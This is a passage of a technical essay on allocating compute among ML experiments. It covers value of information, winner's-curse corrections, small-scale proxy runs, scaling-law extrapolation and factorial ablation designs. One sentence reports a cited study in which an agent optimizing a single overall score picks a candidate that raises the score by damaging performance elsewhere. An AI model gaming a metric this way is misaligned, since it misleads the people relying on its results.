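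### Experiments that lead to other experiments

These calculations count only an experiment's effect on the next decision, but some experiments are useful mainly because of the questions they open. Suppose an exploratory run has a 10% chance of producing five new ideas, each with a 40% chance of helping. With a crude test, each new idea is worth 134 units, which is 86 more than the idea it would replace in the queue. Five such ideas would add 430 units, so the exploratory run is worth 43, nearly as much as a crude test. If the new ideas had only the usual 30% chance of helping, the run would be worth nothing, because the team already has more ideas like that than it can test.

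In principle the team could plan whole sequences of experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a formula for the cheapest sequence that settles a set of hypotheses H:

$$C(H) = \min_i \left\{ c_i + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, C(H \text{ after result } x \text{ of experiment } i) \,\right] \right\}$$

The expected cost C(H) is the cost c<sub>i</sub> of the next experiment plus the average cost of the work that remains once its result x is known. The team picks the experiment that minimizes this total. The full calculation soon becomes impractical. There are about 254 million ways to choose five experiments in order from a list of 50, even before allowing for results to change the plan, so in practice people look one or two steps ahead.

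The best order is easier to work out when all of a project's tasks must succeed. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning uncertain projects, compares an easy task that takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success with a hard one that takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task saves 24 minutes on average, because there is a 10% chance that it fails and the team can skip the four-hour task. Starting with the hard task gives a 60% chance of skipping the 30-minute task, which saves only 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should go first. In general, the task with the larger (1 − p)/t should come first, where p is the probability of success and t is the time or GPU-hours the task takes. A team can sort any number of tasks this way because comparing neighboring pairs is enough to find the best order, although the essay treats the method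 as impractical for many tasks because of the number of possible orders.

In this example, the order depends on when a failure becomes visible. If a task can fail at any point rather than only at the end, the essay's calculation puts the hard task slightly ahead. That is a good reason to make failures show early. The essay recommends a quick check of every part before finishing any of them, such as inspecting a few thousand examples before preparing a whole dataset. It also suggests testing a "cheating" version of a difficult component, which uses information the real component won't have. If that version doesn't help, there is no point in building the real one.

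Discussing an experiment also costs money. At $100 an hour per person, a half-hour discussion among four people costs $200, the price of one unit of compute. If the test would cost 50 units, the discussion is worth the money when it has a better than 1-in-50 chance of showing that the test is pointless. If the run would take only ten GPU-hours, the discussion costs ten times as much as the run, so the team should just run it. AI predictions could make this screening cheaper. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used them to pick three experiments out of every 16.

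### When the estimates are wrong

The case for five crude tests is more fragile than it looks. The table gives the average payoff if the team keeps adopting whatever passes, but one of its assumptions is wrong.

| What is actually true | One accurate test | Five crude tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as the team assumed | 156 | 240 |
| Changes help 27% of the time, not 30% | 128 | 111 |
| Changes help 15% of the time | 18 | −405 |
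| The crude test is right 60% of the time, not 65% | 156 | 60 |

Nobody can tell just by thinking whether an idea has a 27% or a 30% chance of helping. People tend to be overconfident about their own ideas, and in this example overconfidence is much more dangerous with crude tests, because they let through so many changes that don't help. The best remedy is to keep a record of estimates and results. If the team gave each of 40 past ideas a 30% chance and only six helped, the right number is nearer 15%. Sudijono and colleagues recommend doing this on a larger scale, by estimating the spread of true effects from a company's past experiments. It is also better to measure how often small tests are right about a large model than to guess.

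Even if a team's estimates are unbiased, the experiment it picks for having the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, because a high estimate is partly good luck (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). In auctions, this problem is called the winner's curse, because whoever most overestimates the prize tends to win it. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million, according to a review that *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites.

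Suppose each of the team's 50 experiments is worth 48 units, and the errors in its guesses have a standard deviation of 30 units. The six highest guesses will average about 97, twice the true value. If a coding agent lengthens the list to 1,000 ideas of the same quality, the top six guesses will average about 132, although each experiment is still worth 48.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options whose estimates had a standard error of 1. When the options were equally good, the true value of the one with the highest estimate was on average 0.85 below that estimate. The gap fell to 0.54 when the true values were one standard error apart, and to 0.07 when they were three apart. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) fixed.

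The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to pull each estimate toward the average:

$$\text{corrected} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

Here m is the average value of such experiments, τ is how much their true values vary, and s is the typical error of the estimate. With m = 48 and τ = 15, a wild guess of 120 with an error of 45 shrinks to 55, while a well-founded estimate of 80 with an error of 15 shrinks only to 64, so the experiment with the well-founded estimate should now be run first.

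If all the guesses are equally rough, the correction doesn't change the ranking. The choice can then be sound even if the team overestimates the payoff, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out for decision trees. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) likewise found that uncorrected averages work well for picking the best treatment in an experiment, but that corrections matter for predicting how well it will do. A team with compute to spare also needs the corrected estimate to decide whether the last experiment on its list is worth running.

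The winner's curse applies again after the experiments, when the team adopts the changes that did best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Shrinking every result by the same rule cut the average error by 12%. Shrinking large effects less cut it by 21%, because the uniform rule shrank the real successes too much.

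Another remedy is to test the winner again on fresh data. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), AI models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the best-scoring version. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused problems took a tenth more compute and reduced the error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, so a retest this small mainly catches greatly overstated gains.

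Teams also tend to overvalue experiments whose results are easy to measure. A small run can reliably show whether a new optimizer lowers the training loss, but the optimizer is useful only if it saves compute in large runs without breaking them. If the small-run loss predicts this correctly only 55% of the time, the experiment is worth nothing, however precise the measurement. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an agent optimizes a single overall score and picks a candidate that scores higher by damaging performance somewhere that matters. Measuring that score more precisely would make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

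### Intuition against arithmetic

An experienced researcher might object that these calculations only make guesses look rigorous. If changing an estimate from 30% to 27% reverses the answer, the arithmetic has added nothing to the hunch behind the 30%. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) raises the deeper problem that scientists usually have no clear utility function to put into the formula. One researcher Forethought interviewed likewise saw little room for improvement.

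The objection holds when the estimates for two experiments are within a factor of two of each other. In that case, the team may as well go with its hunch. But the hunch depends on the same 30% figure, and the calculation at least shows how much. The calculation also catches mistakes that don't depend on precise numbers, such as running a test that can't change the decision or spending a week's compute on one idea while dozens wait. Netflix had plenty of experienced experimenters, yet Sudijono and colleagues estimated that it was running far too few tests.

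This doesn't prove that teams that make these estimates do better research. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* reports that its author went from little progress in over a year to finishing a project every four months, but this is one person's experience, and he had changed other habits at the same time. Still, the arithmetic takes only minutes, so it doesn't have to help often to be worth doing before a run that uses thousands of GPU-hours.

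### A procedure for one week's compute

1. For each experiment, write down the decision it would inform and what the team would do today without it.
2. Write down what the team would do after each possible result. If the answer is always the same, drop the experiment unless it could open better questions than the ones in the queue.
3. Estimate the gain if the change helps and the loss if it doesn't, in GPU-hours. Take the chance of success from the record of similar ideas.
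4. Work out the value of perfect information. For a change the team would otherwise reject, this is the chance of success times the gain. For one it would otherwise adopt, it is the chance of failure times the loss. Drop any experiment that costs more than this.
5. Estimate how often the test would be right, and calculate its value. Do the same for a cheaper version.
6. Pull each value toward the average for past experiments, and pull the wildest guesses furthest.
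7. Divide by the GPU-hours, including repeats and likely crashes. Sort, and go down the list until the budget runs out.
8. Look for a large run that didn't fit, tests that duplicate each other, changes that exclude each other, and results that would come too late.
9. Halve the chances of success and sort again. Where crude tests drop out, consider a more accurate test on fewer ideas.
10. Retest anything that looks like a success before adopting it. Record the estimates next to the results, and sort the list again before spending the next week's compute.

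## Testing an idea at small scale first

The team's five crude tests would lose three quarters of their value if they were right 60% of the time instead of 65%. These tests are proxy experiments, smaller or shorter versions of an experiment that researchers run to predict the full experiment's result. What the team shrinks and what it measures determine how well small runs predict large ones, and therefore how tightly compute limits progress.

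### Four ways to shrink an experiment

The team can train a model with fewer parameters, give it less text, train it for fewer steps, or replace a hard test with an easier one. The first two savings multiply, so training a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the text takes a hundredth of the compute.

| What the team shrinks | What this can hide |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Advantages that grow, fade or reverse in larger models |
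| Text | What happens when the good text runs out and the model has to reread it |
| Steps | Methods that start slowly and finish ahead |
| Difficulty of the test | Abilities that don't follow from a lower training loss |

Small models often make a new optimizer look too good. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that the best alternatives to AdamW, a standard choice, gave only modest speedups, which shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings also changed during training, so the leader in a short run could fall behind in a longer one. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Lion and Signum, two optimizers that use only the sign of each update, could beat AdamW in small models that processed a lot of text per update, but they lost that advantage in larger models.

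The better number of times to repeat training data can also change with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of Wikipedia-derived text than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36.

The easiest metric is the loss. It's a fair way to compare two optimizers, because models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) base their method in *Small-Scale Experiments* on this regularity and warn that it no longer holds when the data changes. So the loss is a much worse way to compare two datasets.

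### Extrapolating with a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The most widely used form is

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

where p is the number of parameters and d the number of tokens. The floor, ε, is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other four constants describe how fast the loss approaches the floor. Training takes about 6pd operations, so for any amount of compute c there is a best split between parameters and text. With that split, the loss above the floor is a power of compute:

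$$L - \epsilon \propto c^{-\iota\kappa/(\iota+\kappa)}$$

If ι and κ are both 0.2, the combined exponent is 0.1, and ten times the compute removes about 21% of the loss above the floor. The loss above the floor forms a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, and a team can extend that line to sizes it hasn't trained.

To fit the law, the team trains models of several sizes, tunes each one, and records the final losses. It finds the constants that bring the formula closest to those losses, then tests the formula on a larger model that it left out of the fit. If the prediction is good, the team uses the formula to predict the loss at the size it cares about.

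Small runs have misled developers about how to train large models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from small runs that parameters should grow much faster than training text as compute increased, and developers trained large models on too little text as a result. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the mistake to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how long to warm up the learning rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that the correction was equivalent to 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of 2023's models, assuming that developers had been following the old rule.

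### Two recipes that cross

Suppose the team is choosing between two training recipes, A and B, for a ten-billion-parameter model. Its smallest test is the one-billion-parameter run, which takes 135 GPU-hours. Let x be a run's compute divided by 135 GPU-hours. The loss above the floor is 1.00·x<sup>−0.10</sup> for A and 1.05·x<sup>−0.12</sup> for B.

| Compute per run (x) | A | B | Better recipe |
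|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | A |
| 4 | 0.871 | 0.889 | A |
| 11.5 | 0.783 | 0.783 | Tie |
| 16 | 0.758 | 0.753 | B |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.604 | B |

A beats B at both x = 1 and x = 4, but its lead shrinks from 5% to 2%. When extended, the two lines cross where x<sup>0.02</sup> = 1.05, or x ≈ 11.5, so the team should choose B for the full run at x = 100.

Testing both recipes at x = 1 and x = 4 takes 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 times the compute of the smallest run, or 1,350 GPU-hours. Two full runs would take 200 times the compute of the smallest run, or 27,000 GPU-hours, which is more than five weeks of the team's budget.

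These small gaps in loss correspond to large differences in compute. To match A, B would need 50% more compute at x = 1 but 30% less at x = 100.

Suppose random variation changes each measurement of loss above the floor by about 1%. That is much less than A's 5% lead at x = 1, but extrapolation magnifies errors. The predicted gap at x = 100 has a standard error of nearly 6%, more than the true gap of about 4%.

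| Runs for each recipe | Total compute | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, choose the winner | 2 | Less than 0.1% |
| x = 4, choose the winner | 8 | 7% |
| x = 1 and 4, extrapolate | 10 | 78% |
| x = 1 and 4 with four seeds each, extrapolate | 40 | 93% |
| x = 1 and 16, extrapolate | 34 | 96% |
| x = 1, 4 and 16, extrapolate | 42 | 96% |
| x = 100, choose the winner | 200 | 99.9% |

Running more seeds only at x = 1 would make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Moving the larger test from x = 4 to x = 16 helps more than running every test four times, and it uses less compute. All the extrapolations assume that the lines stay straight up to x = 100 and that the team knows the floor.

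### Copying hyperparameters to a larger model

The comparison is fair only if each run has good hyperparameters, but a full search on the largest model would take too much compute. With an ordinary setup, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider (has more neurons in each layer). Each neuron adds up signals from the whole previous layer, so the same small change to every weight can shift the total much more in a wider network.

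Greg Yang and colleagues found a way around this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Their maximal update parametrization, or µP, rescales the starting weights and updates in each layer according to the layer's width, so that a training step changes what the layer computes by about the same amount in a narrow network as in a wide one. The team builds a narrow model this way, tries many learning rates on it, copies the best one to the wide model, and trains the wide model once. *σTransfer* (2026) recounts that Yang and colleagues carried settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% of the compute of one full training run.

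Copying the best learning rate from a small run works better across model widths than across training lengths. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) tested this on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The best learning rate carried over from 5.6 billion to 20.7 billion parameters, but fell as training grew from 40 billion to 100 billion tokens. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) likewise found that the learning rate didn't carry over when training took more steps with the same amount of text per step. Copying from a model as small as 58 million parameters also made the rate slightly worse.

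*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) adjusts for longer runs by dividing the learning rate by the cube root of the increase in steps, so a run eight times as long gets half the rate. Weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the weights toward zero, may need adjusting too. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that, without this adjustment, copying settings from a small run helps mainly early in training.

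### How often small models pick the right winner

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the largest public test of whether small models can predict which training data will work better in larger ones. The team trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. This took about 820,000 GPU-hours. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and compared every pair of collections. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the collection that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%.

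Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the 300 pairs right, and each used about 2% as much compute as a model with 1 billion parameters. They got about 60 pairs wrong, though many of those were probably close calls where the wrong choice would matter little.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes. Most first predicted the loss from compute and then the benchmark score from the loss. None did better than ranking the collections at a single size with the same compute.

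The two recipes help explain this result, which is surprising if lines cross. Suppose instead that their lines were parallel and 5% apart. Comparing them at x = 1 would almost always give the right answer, while extrapolating from x = 1 and x = 4 would give it only about 80% of the time, because extrapolation magnifies the noise. For pairs like these, extrapolating from so few runs is more accurate than comparing at x = 1 only if more than about one pair in five crosses. Magnusson and colleagues saw many apparent crossings but could not easily tell them from noise.

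Poor tuning may also explain why small models mislead. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. They saw no scaling law with four random hyperparameter settings at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256.

Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team would need to try 37 random settings at the smaller size to have a 95% chance of finding one that good, but only 10 at the larger size.

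Each dataset has its own best learning rate, so training on all of them with the same settings, as researchers usually do, can favor one of them. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a slightly higher learning rate could reverse the ranking of a dataset and a more heavily deduplicated version of it.

Their remedy is to train the small models at a learning rate far too low for normal use. After one step with learning rate η, the change in loss on held-out text is roughly

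$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell$$

The first term measures how closely the direction that reduces training loss matches the direction that reduces held-out loss. The second depends on H, the curvature of the held-out loss, and can reverse the ranking when η is large. When η is tiny, the second term is negligible compared with the first.

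Wang and colleagues tested whether a small model could rank 23 datasets in the same order as larger models. They trained a 125-million-parameter model with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, and compared its ranking with that of carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. The rank correlation rose above 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they ranked the datasets by loss on a fixed collection of text, and the best dataset by that measure may not produce the best coding model.

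*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for measurements on small models that rank datasets better than benchmark accuracy or ordinary loss do. Its target size is also 1 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable test at the size of today's leading models, so a laboratory that applies the 80% figure to a final training run is extrapolating beyond the sizes tested.

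### Choosing what to measure

A benchmark is useful at small scale if the differences between models are large compared with the random variation in their scores. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a ratio:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{(\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}) / \text{mean score}}{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints} / \text{mean score}}$$

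The signal comes from a group of models that used similar amounts of compute. The noise comes from checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, so measuring it takes no extra training runs. Heineman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

Switching from counting correct answers to measuring bits per byte improved many benchmarks. Bits per byte is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A small model may fail nearly every math problem, but better training data may raise the probability it assigns to correct answers long before it starts getting problems right.

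| Benchmark | Decision accuracy with the usual score | Decision accuracy with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH (harder math) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of 30 tasks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

These figures are for models with 150 million parameters predicting the ranking at 1 billion. *Signal and Noise* defines decision accuracy using the same metric at both sizes, so the 90% for Minerva MATH measures how well small models predict the larger models' ranking by bits per byte, not by how many problems they solve. Magnusson and colleagues changed only the small models' metric. Using the probability of the correct answer raised decision accuracy on two coding benchmarks from near chance to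 about 80%, but it didn't help on two math benchmarks, which became predictable only when the large models' metric changed too.

Averaging the scores of a model's last few checkpoints also helps and takes almost no extra compute. When Heineman and colleagues averaged checkpoints at both sizes, decision accuracy on the 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3% for models with 60 million parameters. Dropping noisy questions can also help. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using only the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios made decisions 2.6 points more accurate than using the full test.

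### Gains that appear only at scale

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, are a historical example of lines with different slopes. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds and found that the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending their lines to the compute of 2023's leading models gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers.

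Most other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same benefit at every size, and together they saved less than a factor of ten in compute. So researchers can trust a small test for many routine improvements, but it may badly undervalue the rare one that matters most. The transformer was already well ahead in small models, but a change like recipe B, which starts out behind, would fail a small test. Gundlach and colleagues note that such changes may exist, and nobody knows how many of them researchers have discarded.

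The factor of 352 is much less certain than the factor of 29. It relies on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in either slope would change it a lot. More tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that so many of the gains favor large models because researchers developed them while scaling up compute. If so, researchers with a fixed amount of compute might find more ideas that also work in small models.

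Rankings may also reverse as models grow in post-training, when developers teach a model to prefer good answers. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that SimPO came last among five methods on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and first at 7 billion, with 85.8%. This is weak evidence because Li trained only a small set of added weights for the larger models, part of SimPO's lead came from neatly formatted answers, and Li didn't test the best method at 1.5 billion parameters on the larger model.

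### Failures and abilities that small runs miss

Large training runs sometimes fail in ways that small ones don't at normal settings. In one failure, the scores that determine how much attention each part of the input gets keep growing until training breaks down. Researchers had seen this in an image model with 22 billion parameters. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced it in small models by raising the learning rate, and the remedy used in large models also worked in the small ones. A team can therefore test its old and new training recipes on small models, raising the learning rate until each fails. If the new recipe fails at a much lower learning rate, the team should be wary of it even if it performs better at normal settings.

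Abilities that appear only at larger scale are harder to test for. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on many tasks stays flat and then jumps, gets worse before it improves, or follows no clear trend. Lourie and colleagues cite an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. If performance is flat at every size the team can train, fitting a curve to it won't show when it will jump. Bits per byte can reveal progress while the task score is flat, but the math results in *DataDecide* show that this doesn't always work.

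### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a reward for doing well, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Its training data therefore changes as it improves, which makes small runs harder to trust.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this in language models that solve math problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved, R, after compute C:

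$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R<sub>0</sub> is the share solved before this training, and A is the ceiling. The model has made half its total gain at C<sub>mid</sub>, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C<sub>mid</sub>.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. The extrapolation covered only a factor of two in compute, much less than in pretraining, and the model was the same throughout. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the fits leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is too irregular. That alone is the compute of 11 of the team's smallest runs, on a faster chip.

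Early leads were often misleading. Small batches, meaning fewer problems per update, learned faster at first but ended at a lower performance ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three identical runs, so smaller differences mean little. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than that variation.

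The ceiling is partly an assumption. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, with compute on a logarithmic scale, a curve that levels off at a ceiling and a straight line both fitted its runs well. The two give very different forecasts for a run a hundred times longer.

Longer extrapolations have worked in games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small runs to predict how well agents with up to 100 times as much compute would do in two games. They measured performance with Elo ratings, as in chess, treating each game level as a match won by the agent with the higher score. The average game score couldn't be predicted this way because it doesn't rise smoothly as an agent learns. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the ratings by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, that means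 an agent with ten times the compute of another beats it on about 80% of levels.

Zheng and colleagues also used their small runs to predict good hyperparameters. With ten times the compute, the predicted settings scored 32.0 in one game, and the best settings from a full search scored 32.3. But in the other game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue that some environments will have no scaling law.

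A small model can also fail because it never earns a reward to learn from. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models received a reward only for completing a long task. The 7-billion-parameter model learned quickly, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed little early progress. A team that tested only the smaller model might have abandoned the method.

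### Building a ladder of scales

Researchers often test ideas on a ladder of scales, a series of model sizes each several times larger than the last. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely spaced sizes, with two to fit the scaling law and one to check it. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. A team can therefore try hundreds of hyperparameter settings at the smallest size, and AI agents can run many of these tests unattended.

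They tried this on the question of whether transformers should normalize their internal signals before or after each main computation, which had taken the field nearly three years to answer. For normalizing after, which is harder to tune, they trained 511 models with 4 million parameters, 512 with 34 million and 128 with 134 million. For normalizing before, they trained 128 at each size. The study took about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a model with 1 billion parameters.

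Normalizing first was easier to tune and did better over the sizes Lourie and colleagues tested, which matches what most developers now do. The results were less clear when extrapolated much further. Normalizing afterward eventually did better if each design had its own floor in the scaling law, but never did if they shared one. Small runs provide very little information about the floor, so the researchers gave more weight to the results near the sizes they had trained.

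The runs that use the least compute aren't enough on their own to forecast large runs. *Spend Less, Fit Better* compared fits on eight prediction problems. A score of 1 meant a perfect forecast of the large runs, and 0 meant a forecast no better than guessing their average. Fits to the half of the available runs that used the least compute scored 0.32 on average, and fits to the half that used the most scored 0.61. A selection that mixed sizes scored 0.79, using 10% of the total compute on most of the problems.

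Repeating runs helps more at some scales than at others. With runs at x = 1, 4 and 16, an error at x = 16 shifts the forecast for x = 100 about 4.5 times as much as the same error at x = 4. But runs at x = 16 also take the most compute to repeat, so per GPU-hour, an extra repeat improves the forecast most at x = 1 and least at x = 4.

The middle rung is therefore the natural one to skip. In the example, dropping x = 4 saves 8 of the 42 units of compute and leaves the chance of choosing B at about 96%. But with only two points the team can't tell whether the results follow a straight line, so it should skip x = 4 only for the kinds of changes that have followed one before.

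The smallest test is worth skipping when the effect can't show up at that size, for example because small models score at chance or never earn a reward. The first useful size is the smallest at which the existing recipe makes measurable progress. Some ideas don't need the larger tests either. If a change loses by 5% at x = 1 and again at x = 16, another test is unlikely to change the result. A team may not need a large test before adopting a change that is easy to undo, but it does need one for a change that will go into the final training run.

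The team should test the winners at the next larger size, along with any losing recipe whose gap is closing fast enough to disappear before full size. Advancing only the winners is a common mistake, and it would eliminate recipe B at x = 1. The team should also occasionally advance an idea that looks like a clear failure, because otherwise it will never find out how many good ideas its small tests reject.

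## Planning an ablation study

An ablation removes or swaps a component of a system to measure what it contributes. Suppose four of the team's changes have each passed a test against the old recipe, and a model that includes all four scores well. Before the final training run, the team wants to know which of the four it needs, because each extra component adds code to maintain and can break.

Researchers usually remove one component at a time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, calls this leave-one-out. It also describes add-one-in, which starts from the baseline and adds the components one after another. *AblateCell* (2026), which presents an AI agent that reproduces published models of cells and then ablates them, defines the leave-one-out effect of component c<sub>i</sub> as

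$$\Delta_i = f(C) - f(C \setminus \{c_i\})$$

where C is the full set of components and f is the model's score. It counts a component as critical if removing it changes the score by at least 5%.

A leave-one-out ablation of four components takes five training runs, one for the full model and one for each removal. The results are easy to read, but they can be badly misleading if the components interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present.

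### Components that overlap

Components A and B might each add 3 points alone but only 3 points together, perhaps because both prevent the same kind of unstable training.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60 | 63 |
| With A | 63 | 63 |

Removing either A or B alone from the full model doesn't change the score, so both look useless, but removing both loses 3 points. Add-one-in is no better, because it credits all 3 points to whichever component the team happens to add first.

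*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports possible overlap among the four components of a model that maps land use. Removing each component on its own lowered the model's score by amounts that add up to 0.0284, but the full model beat the bare network underneath it by 0.0925. The paper attributes the difference to overlap, which is plausible, but the model was never trained with all four components switched off, so some other difference between the full model and the bare network could explain part of the gap.

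Conversely, leave-one-out ablation overstates the total contribution of components that depend on each other. The system in *Feature Engineering for Agents* (2025), which uses a language model to help monitor other models, reached 88.3% accuracy. Removing one of three steps lowered accuracy by 67.8, 65.2 or 19.1 points, depending on the step. These drops add up to 152.1 points, more than the system's entire accuracy, because each drop includes gains that the step produces only in combination with the others.

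Deleting a component from a trained model saves the compute of a new run, but a team choosing a training recipe needs to retrain, because deletion doesn't show how a model trained without the component would perform. Later parts of the network may adjust to the deletion, so the result can understate what the component did, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains. The result can also overstate what the component did. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) found that in models with a certain kind of normalization, deleting a component and retraining without it gave results that differed by roughly a factor of ten, because the deletion also cut a path that carried other information.

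### Testing every combination

A full factorial design runs every combination of the components, which for A and B means the four cells of the table. The main effect of A is the average score with A minus the average score without it, or 63 − 61.5 = 1.5. The interaction, written AB, is half the difference between A's effect when B is present and its effect when B is absent, or (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5. Adding the interaction to the main effect gives A's effect when B is present (0), and subtracting it from the main effect gives A's effect when B is absent (3).

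If an ablation study tests every combination of components, each new component doubles the number of runs. Four components take 16 runs, or 2,160 GPU-hours with the team's one-billion-parameter model. Ten take 1,024 runs, which would use 28 weeks of the team's compute budget.

Most teams don't need everything that a full factorial measures. From 16 runs, the team could estimate the average score, four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, point out that interactions among three or more components are often small enough to ignore. If so, the team needs only a carefully chosen fraction of the runs.

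### Four components in eight runs

To build a half fraction, the team lists all eight combinations of A, B and C, with a plus for "present" and a minus for "absent". It then multiplies the three signs in each row and includes D in that run if the product is plus. The scores in this example are invented.

| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | 60 |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | 64 |
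| 3 | − | + | − | + | 64 |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | 63 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | 63 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | 65 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | 65 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | 66 |

The four runs with A average 64.5 and the four without it average 63, so A's main effect is 1.5. Each of the other components is present in exactly half of the runs with A and half of the runs without it, so their main effects cancel out. In general, with N runs, scores y and signs z,

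$$\text{effect} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, y_i$$

For the interaction AB, z is A's sign times B's sign, which gives + − − + + − − + for runs 1 to 8. C's sign times D's gives the same sequence, so no calculation on these eight scores can separate AB from CD. Statisticians call such effects aliases.

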